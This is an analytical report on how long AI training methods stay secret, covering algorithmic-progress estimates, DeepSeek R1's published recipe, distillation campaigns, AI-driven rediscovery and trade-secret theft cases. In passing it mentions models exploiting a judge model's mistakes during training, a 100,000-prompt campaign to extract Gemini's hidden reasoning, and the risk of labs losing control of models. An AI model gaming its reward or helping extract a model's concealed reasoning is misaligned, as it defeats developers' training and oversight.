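Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) give the lowest recent estimate, 2.1 times a year, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They estimated the effect of particular innovations instead of fitting a trend to existing models. The last column of the table squares each central estimate to show what two years of progress would be worth if all of it stayed secret.

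| Source | What it estimates | Gain per year | Range | Gain over two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 2.8 | 1.8–6.3 | 8 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Selected innovations, 2012–2023 | 2.1 | Not stated as a yearly range | 4.4 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Benchmark performance of leading models | 6 | 1–50 | 36 |
| Epoch AI | One author's guess for all training | 10 | 2–50 | 100 |
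| MIRI | Catch-up to existing capabilities | 16–60 | 2–200 (forecast) | 256–3,600 |

### What a stolen method is worth without chips

A single yearly rate implies that an algorithm helps a small training run as much as a large one. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by training small models with older and newer designs. Most of the newer components they tried cut the compute needed by less than half, and all of them together cut it by less than a factor of ten. The transformer's advantage over the design it replaced, the long short-term memory network (LSTM), was larger and grew with scale. It was 7.9-fold at a modest level of performance, 29-fold at a higher one and, by extrapolation, about 77-fold at the scale of training runs in 2017.

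Extending these trends to 2023, they estimate a total gain of 3,360 times since 2012. On a logarithmic scale, 88 per cent of that gain comes from the transformer and a better rule for balancing model size against the amount of training text, both of which bring larger benefits at larger scales. For a very small model trained with about 10¹⁶ calculations, all the algorithmic progress might have amounted to only a factor of 20.

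A rival with fewer chips gains less from stealing a method of this kind. By the study's figures, the advantage of a modern transformer over an LSTM grows by about 63 per cent a year as compute grows 4.1-fold. At that rate, a rival with a tenth of the leader's compute would get roughly 45 per cent of the leader's gain, and one with a thousandth would get about 9 per cent. Chip controls therefore reduce the value of stolen algorithms modestly for a large Chinese company that can muster a tenth of the compute for an American training run, and much more for a small group.

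Theft could still save a rival with few chips much of the research. A method that works well only at large scale may look useless in small experiments, so finding it takes expensive trials, many of which fail. A thief who learns which method succeeded can skip those trials. Effective compute doesn't include this saving because it counts only the final training run.

The same study gives a reason not to follow Aschenbrenner, who told readers to "trust the trendline", in projecting past rates of algorithmic progress onto future secrets. Suppose a company trains ever larger mixture-of-experts models. Its algorithms seem to improve by 63 per cent a year when compared with an LSTM, but their advantage over an ordinary transformer stays constant at twofold. A rival that already uses transformers gains only from later advances, and no trend measured from 2012 can show how large that gain will be.

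These results are tentative because the largest models tested had 29 million weights, and the estimates for 2023 extend the trends to training runs roughly 100,000 times larger than the LSTM runs. The experiments also left out better data and reinforcement learning, two of the areas where Aschenbrenner expected breakthroughs. Epoch AI notes that models had recently improved without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data explains this more easily than algorithms that need scale. If so, more of the newest know-how may be useful to a rival with few chips.

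### Doubts about the race

Dependence on scale also affects Aschenbrenner's timeline. He expected automated researchers to produce ten years of algorithmic progress, at least a 100,000-fold gain, in one year. If many gains appear only in larger training runs, the researchers will have to wait for more chips, however clever or numerous they are. According to the Epoch AI article, this bottleneck will probably be strong, and the chance of such a year is about 15 per cent. Automated researchers might still achieve it by finding methods that work well without more compute, or by improving the training data. Aschenbrenner himself acknowledged large uncertainty and thought progress could stall at the data wall.

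The case for emergency secrecy depends heavily on this disagreement. If progress suddenly accelerates, a one-year lead could become enormous before anyone catches up. If progress stays gradual, the same lead may matter as little as the time espionage saved the Soviet bomb project. Even a 15 per cent chance of sudden acceleration might justify expensive precautions if they worked and did not create comparable dangers.

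Another objection is that treating AI methods as weapons secrets could intensify the race Aschenbrenner feared. He thought the Chinese government did not yet fully believe in artificial general intelligence, or AGI, by which he meant AI able to do nearly all the mental work that people can do remotely. American security therefore only had to stay ahead of China's growing interest. But a visible programme to guard AI as if it were a bomber could persuade Chinese leaders of its importance, as the disappearance of papers on fission alerted Flerov in 1942. One reply is that Chinese leaders can already see what is at stake from the products and the vast spending on data centres, whether or not the government guards the methods.

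Aschenbrenner also defended secrecy as a way to improve safety. He argued that a lead of one or two years would leave time to solve safety problems and cope with new weapons, while a lead of one or two months would force both sides to rush. This resembles Bostrom's argument about narrowing gaps between developers and has the same weakness, since a lead helps only if the leader spends the time on safety.

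Aschenbrenner thought it reckless to assume that the United States could stay ahead even if its methods leaked, because China might be able to build much larger data centres. If he is right, dependence on scale would work against the United States, since a rival with more compute would gain more from a stolen method than its inventor did.

### His forecasts in late 2026

By October 2026, Aschenbrenner's forecast that AI would move from chatbots to agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, had largely come true. His deadline for AI that can do an AI researcher's job had not yet passed. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI reported that, by its own assessment, it had built an "automated research intern" that could complete well-defined tasks of a few days under human direction. Its target for a fully automated AI researcher was March 2028. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended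 AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) reported that agents did all the engineering for two research projects, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. These findings make his date look somewhat early, but not absurd.

Algorithmic progress is too hard to measure to tell whether Aschenbrenner's forecast was right. He expected algorithms to become 10 to 1,000 times more efficient in the four years after GPT-4, with a best guess of 100. If efficiency grew 2.1 times a year, the four-year gain would be about 19 times, while growth of 6 times a year would make it about 1,300.

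Aschenbrenner was right that leading American companies would keep publishing less about their best methods. He also predicted that they would leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months, or by June 2026. Outsiders cannot verify whether the leaks happened, because a successful theft may leave no public trace. DeepSeek's quick release of a rival to OpenAI's o1 casts doubt on his assumption that American companies would be years ahead if they kept their secrets. It does not prove a leak, since DeepSeek published a method of its own.

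## OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek-R1 and how long an algorithmic lead lasts

OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of its reasoning model o1, on 12 September 2024 without publishing the training method. DeepSeek released R1, a model with similar benchmark scores to o1, 130 days later, on 20 January 2025, along with its weights and a paper on how to train it. Because DeepSeek published so much, this is the best-documented test of whether a company can keep a secret method from competitors, although outsiders still do not know how much DeepSeek learned from OpenAI's models.

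### The recipe DeepSeek published

DeepSeek first built an experimental model, R1-Zero, to test whether a model could learn to reason from rewards alone. The company started with a version of DeepSeek-V3 that had been trained only to predict text, and gave it mathematics, programming and logic problems whose answers a program could check. The model earned one reward for a correct final answer and another for keeping its reasoning separate from that answer. DeepSeek did not use a second AI model to judge the reasoning, because a model in long training can learn to exploit the judging model's mistakes.

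The training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares a model's attempts at the same problem with one another. For each problem the model writes a group of answers, 16 in this case, and the algorithm calculates how each one did relative to the group:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct and earn a reward of 1, while the other 12 earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 answers are right or all are wrong, none has an advantage and the model learns nothing from that problem, so the developer needs problems that the model solves only some of the time. An older, widely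 used method also trains a second network, often as large as the first, to predict the reward of a partly written answer. GRPO doesn't need this second network, so it takes less computation.

During training, R1-Zero's average score on the 2024 AIME, the olympiad qualifying exam on which OpenAI had tested o1, rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent. Its answers grew longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches, although DeepSeek had given it no examples of this. But its reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek therefore trained R1 itself in four stages:

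1. It trained the V3 base model on a few thousand readable worked solutions.
2. It repeated the reinforcement learning, with an extra reward for staying in one language.
3. It had the resulting model write many solutions and kept the good ones, about 600,000 in all. It added 200,000 examples of other work, such as writing and factual questions, and trained the base model afresh on the whole set.
4. It ran a second round of reinforcement learning, which combined checkable problems with rewards for helpful and harmless answers.

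The paper also described two approaches that failed. One scored each step of the reasoning separately, and the other searched through a tree of possible solutions, as Go programs do with moves. A rival who reads this can skip some expensive experiments. DeepSeek did not release its training data or code, and Hugging Face soon started a project to reconstruct them.

Applying the method cost little. DeepSeek later said the additional training for R1 took about 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000 at rental prices. That is about 5 per cent of the roughly 2.8 million chip-hours used to train V3, though it excludes failed experiments. An insight like this is therefore valuable and quick to use for a company that already has a strong base model.

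DeepSeek compared R1 with the version of o1 from December 2024, for which it relied on OpenAI's published results:

| Test | o1, December 2024 | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 79.2% | 79.8% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics problems) | 96.4% | 97.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 75.7% | 71.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 48.9% | 49.2% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 47.0% | 30.1% |

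The AIME result is an average over only 30 problems, so the difference of 0.6 points is not meaningful. R1 equalled o1 in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers, and trailed it in science and especially in factual knowledge. On the AIME, R1 was well ahead of o1-preview, which had scored 44.6 per cent according to OpenAI. But OpenAI had shown test results for o1's successor, o3, in December, a month before R1 came out, so it may already have been using a more advanced method than the one DeepSeek had matched.

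### Research, public hints or distillation

Much of what DeepSeek needed was public before o1 appeared. According to *How AI Is Learning to Think in Secret* (2026), anonymous users of the web forum 4chan were describing the basic technique in late 2020, having found that GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, could solve mathematics problems it had previously failed if they asked it to show its work. In 2022 researchers at Stanford and Google published STaR, which trains a model on its own explanations when they lead to correct answers. DeepSeek itself published GRPO in February 2024, seven months before o1-preview.

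When OpenAI announced o1, it disclosed that the model was trained with reinforcement learning and published several complete examples of its reasoning. Competitors then knew that the approach was worth a large investment. In November 2024 the Allen Institute for AI, an American nonprofit, published a similar technique called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, described its own reasoning model in the same week as R1. Mark Chen, a research leader at OpenAI, wrote that DeepSeek had "independently found some of the core ideas" behind o1.

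Truth on the Market's *AI's Scientific Ethos and the Moat That Wouldn't Hold* argues that the norms of AI research systematically undermine any one firm's ability to hoard knowledge. Its example is the transformer, which Google published voluntarily. The o1 case is a harder test because OpenAI had broken with those norms. The general method still became public within months because other groups continued to follow them.

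The claim that DeepSeek distilled OpenAI's models concerns data rather than ideas. In January 2025 OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that it had seen some evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI models, which OpenAI's terms of service forbid. Bloomberg reported that Microsoft's security researchers had noticed people they believed were linked to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's API in the autumn of 2024. Neither company published its evidence.

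DeepSeek replied in September 2025, when *Nature* published the peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper. It told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. It conceded that the web pages used to train V3, R1's base model, contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3 might have absorbed some of their knowledge indirectly. But it said this was not deliberate, and that it had stopped collecting the pages in July 2024, before o1-preview came out. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, one of the referees, said he could not be certain that DeepSeek had used no OpenAI examples, but other groups' replications led him to think that the recipe alone could explain R1's performance.

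The replications suggest that DeepSeek could have developed its method without o1's outputs. Within days of the release, researchers at Berkeley reported that reinforcement learning on checkable answers had taught a model with only three billion weights to check its own work in a number game, for about $30 and without any o1 outputs. OpenAI had also hidden o1's full reasoning, which would have been the most useful material to copy. OpenAI's models could still have contributed to DeepSeek's base model or worked examples. DeepSeek most likely developed the method itself, from public research and the knowledge that OpenAI had succeeded, and may have saved time and money through distillation.

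### What the measured lag can show

Epoch AI measures how long followers usually take to catch up, which one case cannot show. Its Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks to place models on one scale. For each model that advances the frontier, Epoch AI looks for the first open-weight model to reach the same level. On this measure, open-weight models were about three months behind on average up to October 2025, and about four months behind in 2026.

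Chinese developers, the rivals that advocates of state secrecy have in mind, were further behind. In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps of four to 14 months. The figure for open-weight models is lower partly because it includes Western models such as Meta's Llama.

Government testers report lags of similar length. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute put open-weight models four to seven months behind on cyber tasks, which cover only one field but one that greatly interests security agencies. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, judged in May 2026 that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier.

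All these estimates depend on the choice of tests. Developers can tune a model for well-known benchmarks, which makes the gap look smaller than it is in ordinary use. The gap also varies widely by subject: R1 was not behind the December version of o1 in mathematics but was far behind it in factual recall. The tests also usually compare released models, while the leading companies may have better ones that they use only internally.

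Even a perfect measurement of the lag would not give the lifetime of a secret. If a follower finds the leader's method independently and then uses it, the two are related as follows:

capability lag = lifetime of the secret + follower's training time − leader's delay before release

Suppose a company discovers a method in January and releases a model built with it eight months later, in September. A rival discovers the method in November, ten months after the company did, trains for two months and releases an equally capable model the following January. The releases are 10 + 2 − 8 = 4 months apart, even though the method stayed secret for ten months.

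Something similar may have happened with o1. Reuters reported in November 2023 that OpenAI had made progress on a project called Q*, which could solve school mathematics problems. If that work already contained the essential idea, the method stayed secret for up to 14 months rather than four. OpenAI has not published enough about the project to settle this. Both periods are far shorter than the nearly seven years that GCHQ kept the idea of public-key cryptography to itself.

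A shortage of chips can make a company lag even if the leader has no secrets. RAND's figures imply that algorithms improve about threefold a year and that training compute grows about fivefold. Over four months, that means a gain of about 1.4 times from algorithms and 1.7 times from training compute, or roughly 2.5 times in effective compute. A Chinese company with the same algorithms as OpenAI but only 40 per cent of its compute would therefore still be about four months behind. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in July 2024 that his company's problem had never been money but the ban on shipments of advanced chips.

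Distillation has the opposite effect. A follower that trains on the leader's answers may reach the leader's scores, and so shorten the lag, without learning how the leader produced those answers. A lag of four months shows that American secrecy, as companies practised it up to 2026, kept capabilities from rivals for months rather than years, but for all these reasons it does not show that the secrets themselves last four months.

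Some American policy researchers have concluded that companies could publish much more. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues say that most frontier companies in the United States and China probably already understand the industry's general technical trends, such as how performance improves with compute. Publishing these trends would help outsiders study the automation of AI research, and they think it is unlikely to change the balance between the two countries. They make an exception for particular breakthroughs that foreign companies do not yet know about. Companies would then have far less to protect than their whole body of research, but only someone who knows what Chinese companies know could identify those breakthroughs with confidence.

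### Copying a model without knowing its method

To distil a model, a developer sends a large set of questions to a stronger "teacher" model, discards the bad answers and trains its own "student" model on the rest. The developer does not need to know the teacher's architecture, data or training algorithm, so the teacher's owner can keep all of these secret and still lose much of its advantage.

In its paper on R1, DeepSeek compared two ways of improving an open-weight model with 32 billion weights from the Chinese company Alibaba. Reinforcement learning of the kind it had used for R1-Zero brought the model to 47.0 per cent on the AIME. Training it on the 800,000 examples from R1's third stage, most of which R1's predecessor had written, brought it to 72.6 per cent. For a model of this size, training on a stronger model's answers worked better than applying the method that had made that model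 strong.

The American laboratories published much more evidence of distillation in 2026. In February Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed more than 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, few enough for many of them to look like ordinary customers. Anthropic said it had identified the companies from internet addresses, account details and patterns of use. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

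The same month, Google described an attempt to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning with more than 100,000 prompts. OpenAI told a U.S. House committee that DeepSeek was still trying to copy OpenAI's models through disguised connections.

These accusations come from competitors who also want stricter controls on China, and outsiders cannot check the account data. The number of exchanges is also a poor measure of how much a company gained. The 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek are fewer than a fifth of the number of examples in R1's third stage, but they may have been unusually valuable. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria, which provides rewards for training the student model with reinforcement learning, and asked it to write out the reasoning behind finished answers.

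The US government has treated distillation as a national security matter. In an April 2026 memorandum, Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. He promised that the government would share information with American AI companies, help them coordinate their defences and look for ways to hold those responsible accountable. The companies already look for suspicious patterns of use, close accounts and limit access from China. In 2025 Anthropic also barred majority Chinese-owned companies, wherever they were based.

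Exponential View's *The classified frontier* (2026) calls containment "no longer feasible", because companies that block one set of fake accounts soon face another. That goes too far, since blocking accounts makes distillation harder and can slow it, and a company can keep its best model off the market altogether. A model trained only to imitate another's answers will also seldom surpass it, so a rival that wants to lead needs methods of its own. But the argument is sound for any model that millions of people can use, because a company cannot sell access to a model while withholding its answers.

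Trade-secret law permits reverse engineering, so a company that sells an AI product to the public has to rely largely on terms of service that forbid the practice. Rutgers' *Prof. Hrdy Presents at Philadelphia Intellectual Property Law Association (PIPLA)* (2025) describes this as a puzzle that worries trade-secret owners and their lawyers. Camilla Hrdy, the law professor who gave the talk, studies how a company can keep such a product secret while selling it. Even when a breach is clear, the terms are hard to enforce against a company in China that used false names.

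Classifying training methods would not prevent distillation either. Developers can hinder it by withholding some of a model's output from users, as OpenAI did with o1's reasoning, but this also keeps the text from outsiders who study the model's safety.

### When AI can rediscover a secret

Distillation requires a product to copy, but some researchers expect that rivals will soon be able to recover secret methods without one, by having AI systems redo the research. In a talk published on 13 November 2026, Joshua Achiam said that secrecy would no longer be as effective a defence as before, according to ITmedia's *AI時代は「技術を隠す」戦略が通用しない？*. Forbes' *Bivši futurista OpenAI-ja upozorava na AI sisteme* reports that Achiam joined OpenAI in 2017 as a research intern and was its "chief futurist" from February to July 2026.

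Companies and states have maintained their advantages by keeping technology from outsiders. According to an ITmedia article, this secrecy becomes much less useful if AI automates scientific research, because rivals can then develop the same technology on their own. AI systems have already arrived at unpublished scientific findings independently, according to the article.

Such cases need checking, because the model may have been exposed to the finding through a draft, a talk or a researcher's own questions. But the argument does not depend on them. Independent discovery has always limited how long secrets last, and automated researchers would increase the number of researchers working on each problem. A hint could be enough to direct them, as OpenAI's announcement directed human researchers towards reinforcement learning. Mathematicians have already seen this effect. Terence Tao, in a passage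 Willison quotes, compares good open problems to a resource that AI is mining faster than it can be replenished.

AI agents are getting better at some of the work involved. PostTrainBench tests whether they can improve open-weight models through further training, the part of development that R1's recipe belongs to. Scores on it rose from 9.9 per cent in September 2025 to 44.7 per cent, according to *Import AI 468* (Clark, 2026). In *Import AI 455* (2026), Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder who writes the newsletter, put the chance of AI research without any human involvement by the end of 2028 at more than 60 per cent.

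However, the benchmark is only indirect evidence for rediscovery, because agents that train a model well may be applying techniques from published papers, including DeepSeek's. A better test would be to give agents only the literature from before September 2024 and see whether they found a method like o1's, and how much compute they used.

Some secrets are probably also much easier to rediscover than others. An agent can work on a proof or look for a flaw in a cipher with little equipment, and can often check immediately whether it has succeeded. But if a training method's benefits appear only at large scale, a rival with ten thousand tireless researchers and few chips might see nothing promising in its small trials. Achiam's claim is therefore stronger for mathematics and software than for the methods that need the most compute.

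The counterargument is that automated research will help the leader most. The leading company builds the best AI systems for doing research, and if it keeps them for internal use, its rivals must work with weaker ones. Even a lead that stayed the same length would then be worth more. If automation makes progress five times as fast, a rival four months behind would be missing what used to be 20 months of progress. At a halving time of eight months, that lead is equivalent to having about 5.7 times the compute (2^(20/8)), compared with 1.4 times at the old pace.

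Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, expects such an acceleration within the next year or two. In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) predicts that capabilities will improve much faster as AI begins to automate AI research, so he thinks secrecy will matter more. In *Paul Christiano*, an interview with Patel (2026), he called on laboratories to stop improving their algorithms until both their weights and their research secrets are safe from theft. He warned that if they continue without that protection, China could steal the result partway through the acceleration, and American companies could then no longer slow down, even if they were losing control of their models. Christiano was speaking for himself, and his forecast is at the early end of expert opinion.

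Automation might also make secrets easier to keep. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* argues that if AI systems do most of the research, few people need to know about a sudden acceleration, contrary to the common view that hundreds of employees would have to know and no company could hide it. The paper adds that an AI workforce may keep secrets better than a human one. AI systems do not change employers or discuss their work socially. But a spy who copied their weights might obtain the whole workforce, along with whatever it had learned in training.

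These views are more compatible than they look. Achiam is discussing how long a particular method stays exclusive, while Christiano is discussing how much harm a rival could do with it in the meantime. A secret that lasts only three months could still be worth protecting if three months brought as much progress as several years do now. Its value would depend on whether rivals' automated researchers sped up at about the same time, which they probably would if the leader sold access to its best research model.

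Rediscovery could also weaken trade-secret protection, which does not cover information others can readily find out by proper means. In Bloomberg Government's *AI Will Force Trade Secret Calculus Shift, Escalate Tactics* (2026), the trade-secrets lawyer John F. Marsh expects AI to make more information too easy to obtain to qualify for protection, which could eliminate whole categories of secrets, perhaps including customer lists. If a court decided that an ordinary AI agent could work out a training method from public papers, its developer might have no remedy even against someone who had stolen it. Classification does not have this weakness, but it does not bind foreign researchers who find the method themselves.

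### China publishes methods and restricts people

Chinese companies have released many of their strongest models with open weights and detailed papers. Liang explained DeepSeek's policy in the same 2024 interview, saying that closed technology gives only a temporary advantage in a fast-changing field and that even OpenAI's secrecy could not stop others from catching up. In his view, a company's lasting advantage is a team that keeps learning, and publishing earns respect and attracts talented people. Publishing also helps a company with fewer chips than its American competitors, because outside researchers improve its methods for free.

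The openness extends to work that bears on export controls. In *Import AI 482*, Clark describes AscendGYM, a benchmark that the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute built to help AI systems write faster kernels for Huawei's Ascend chips. Kernels are the small programs that carry out a model's basic calculations on a chip. Faster kernels get more work out of Chinese hardware, which matters because American rules restrict the sale of foreign chips to China. Because the institute released the benchmark instead of keeping it private, any Chinese developer can use it and any American can read it.

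The Chinese government has meanwhile tightened its control over researchers. In March 2025 *The Information* reported that some DeepSeek employees could not travel abroad freely and that High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind the company, was holding their passports. Shortly before, *The Wall Street Journal* had reported that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travel to the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal confidential information. Both accounts rest on unnamed sources, and neither shows how many people the limits affect.

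China also controls the export of some algorithms. In August 2020 it added several AI technologies, including speech synthesis and personalised content recommendation, to its list of restricted exports, which require a licence. The US government was then pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok, whose value depends heavily on its recommendation algorithm, and the change gave Beijing a say in any sale. The list covers specific technologies and has not kept DeepSeek from publishing its methods for training language models.

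In 2026 the authorities went further with Manus, an AI agent developer whose Chinese founders had moved the company to Singapore. In December 2025 Meta had agreed to buy it. China's commerce ministry said in January it would examine whether the deal complied with technology export rules, and in March the *Financial Times* reported that two of the founders could not leave China. The government prohibited the purchase in April.

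Restricting researchers can make sense even when their methods are published. A paper such as DeepSeek's gives rivals the method, but the researchers also know which details matter, what went wrong and what the company is trying next. The Soviet Union valued German specialists after 1945 for the same kind of tacit knowledge. The Chinese government may also care less about secrecy than about losing companies and engineers to the United States, which would explain the Manus case at least as well.

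Chinese openness may not last. Alibaba kept the weights of its large Qwen3-Max model private in September 2025, although it continued to release smaller models. If the leading Chinese developers stopped publishing, American companies would lose a source of free methods, and small laboratories everywhere would fall behind. Companies elsewhere that now learn from Chinese papers might take somewhat longer to learn American secrets, but those secrets would be no safer from DeepSeek, which could still make the same discoveries without publishing them.

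## Thefts and alleged thefts from AI companies

A rival that steals a method can use it without spending time rediscovering it or needing a product to distil. Court papers and press reports describe several thefts and alleged thefts from American AI companies since 2022. These cases are the most direct evidence on whether companies can keep their secrets. The best-known criminal conviction, that of Linwei Ding, concerned chips and data-centre software rather than training methods.

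### Linwei Ding and Google's data centres

Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and worked on software for the data centres where the company trains its models. ABC News' *Chinese national arrested after allegedly stealing AI trade secrets from Google* reports that the first indictment, from March 2024, alleged that he began copying confidential files three years into the job and uploaded more than 500 of them in about a year. To avoid detection, he copied the material into Apple Notes, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded those to a personal account.

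The files described the design of Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer. Chinese developers can read about training methods in DeepSeek's papers, but American export controls keep them short of advanced chips. Knowing how to design chips and use them more efficiently may therefore have been more useful to China than another training method.

While still at Google, Ding secretly worked for two Chinese companies, one of which he had founded. One firm paid him $14,800 a month plus bonuses and stock options, according to a New York Times report cited in SFist's *Bay Area Man Arrested For Stealing AI Trade Secrets From Google* (2024). A document promoting his own company cited his experience with Google's platform and included the line, "We just need to replicate and upgrade it." While he was in China, a colleague scanned his badge at a Google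 building to make him appear to be at work. Google did not question him about his uploads until December 2023, more than a year after the copying began. He then resigned and bought a one-way ticket to Beijing, but the FBI arrested him in California.

The Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft* announced four counts of theft of trade secrets against Ding. In February 2025 a new indictment raised the theft counts to seven and added seven counts of economic espionage. According to the Department of Justice (2025), the case was coordinated by a strike force that tries to keep critical technology from hostile states. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on all 14 counts.

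### Stealing for a foreign government

The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 defines two crimes. One is ordinary theft of trade secrets, which carries a maximum sentence of ten years in prison for each count. Prosecutors must prove that the thief meant to use the secret for the economic benefit of someone other than its owner, and intended or knew that this would harm the owner.

Economic espionage, which carries a maximum sentence of 15 years, requires proof that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government, or an organisation or agent working for one. The benefit need not be economic. Stealing for a foreign company qualifies only if a government substantially owns, controls or sponsors the company. In Ding's case, prosecutors relied partly on his application to a state-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai, in which he promised to help China build computing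 infrastructure of an international standard.

Prosecutors do not always charge economic espionage when they say stolen material went abroad. The Department of Justice accuses Samaneh Ghandali, a former Google engineer, of transferring hundreds of files to an outside messaging platform, in channels that bore her and her co-defendants' first names. Prosecutors say some of the material reached Iran, but they charged the defendants with trade secret theft, not economic espionage.

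Both crimes depend on intent, so Ding's conviction does not prove that anyone in China built anything with Google's files. The clearest benefit was to Ding himself, who gained a second salary and something to show investors.

Classifying the files would probably have kept Ding from seeing them, because the government normally gives security clearances only to US citizens and he was a Chinese national. A harsher sentence would have added little deterrence, since he already risked many years in prison. But classification would have required Google to restrict documents its engineers used in their ordinary work. Ding's lawyers argued at trial that the files were not trade secrets because thousands of employees could open them. Google could have limited access more tightly without a new law, although an engineer who works on data-centre software has to see some of its design.

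### The intrusion into OpenAI's forum

In early 2023 a hacker broke into OpenAI's internal messaging system and read a forum where employees discussed their latest technology. According to *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, the breach exposed details of how OpenAI designed its AI systems. The New York Times revealed the incident in July 2024 and reported that the hacker had not reached the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models.

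OpenAI's executives told the staff about the hack in April 2023 but did not inform the public or the FBI. The hacker had taken no customer data, and the executives believed he was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. Aschenbrenner, who then worked at OpenAI, wrote to the board that the company was not doing enough to stop China and other adversaries from stealing its secrets.

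The forum breach comes closest of these cases to a confirmed theft of algorithmic secrets, which can fit in a single message. Outsiders do not know whether the hacker found any such secrets or whether anyone else saw them.

Classification would have made the most difference here. Staff with clearances could not have discussed classified methods on an ordinary company network, so an intruder would not have found them there. Classification would also have slowed research, since the forum let anyone at the company improve on a colleague's idea. OpenAI could also have moved its most sensitive discussions to a closed system on its own, the kind of measure RAND's 2026 standard for algorithmic insights recommends.

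### xAI, OpenAI and staff who change employers

Elon Musk's company xAI claims that OpenAI, a domestic competitor, obtained its secrets by hiring its staff. In August 2025 xAI sued Xuechen Li, an engineer who had worked on its Grok models and accepted a job at OpenAI, alleging that he copied confidential files before he left. Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, temporarily barred him from working on generative AI for OpenAI. In September xAI also sued OpenAI, alleging that it had recruited several xAI employees to obtain source code and methods for building data centres quickly. OpenAI denied this.

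Lin dismissed the complaint against OpenAI in February 2026 but allowed xAI to submit a new version. She found that xAI had described possible misconduct by its former employees but had not alleged facts showing that OpenAI encouraged it or used the stolen material. Even if xAI were right, the secrets would have moved between two American companies. Executive Order 13526 bars officials from classifying information to restrain competition, and classifying a method would not have made it safer from China if OpenAI also knew it.

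Employees can lawfully use most of what they know at a new job. Courts distinguish an employer's trade secrets from a worker's general skill and experience, which the worker may use anywhere. Someone who has spent two years training large models gets better at noticing when a training run is going wrong, and no employer owns that ability. The boundary is harder to draw for failed experiments. A researcher who knows that a method failed at OpenAI will not spend a month trying it at Anthropic. Knowledge of a failure can count as a trade secret, but OpenAI would struggle to prove why the researcher didn't try the method.

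In some places, employers avoid this problem with non-compete agreements, which bar departing staff from joining a rival for a set time. California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and much of Google's AI research are based, has refused to enforce nearly all such agreements since 1872. Its courts also reject the argument that a new job will inevitably lead someone to disclose a former employer's secrets. The former employer has to show that the employee took or used a secret, or threatened to.

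British law is less strict about noncompete agreements. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had kept some departing staff in Britain from joining competitors for up to a year while still paying them. At the pace of algorithmic progress that RAND cites, much of what these researchers knew would be out of date by the time they started their new jobs.

California's ban on non-compete agreements probably helps the United States more than it harms it. The legal scholar Ronald Gilson argued in 1999 that the ban was a main reason Silicon Valley overtook the technology industry around Boston, because engineers who changed jobs spread useful knowledge among local companies. Such moves shorten a company's lead over its American rivals without giving its methods to China. But they also increase the number of people and companies a spy could approach, and the ban protects an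 engineer who leaves for Riyadh or Beijing as much as one who joins a company nearby.

Aschenbrenner wanted employees with critical secrets to have less freedom to leave for another job. Congress would have to override California law to let companies impose such limits. The government usually lets departing intelligence staff take new jobs but requires them to keep classified information secret for life.

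### The recording device at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Someone had wrapped it in toilet paper and installed it about two days earlier, according to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). Executives often used the room to discuss unpublished research, product plans and dealings with the government. On 9 October the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025 and had no permission to use the room. Prosecutors charged him with intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison.

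OpenAI said it used its own AI models to examine the device and identify the employee, according to an Associated Press story in The Times of Israel, *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room* (2026). The company then put a camera in the room, which filmed Alfozan checking behind the television on 5 October. The same day, security staff opened a bag he had left unattended and found a similar recorder next to his identity card, according to CBS News' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee for allegedly planting recording device in company offices*. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data.

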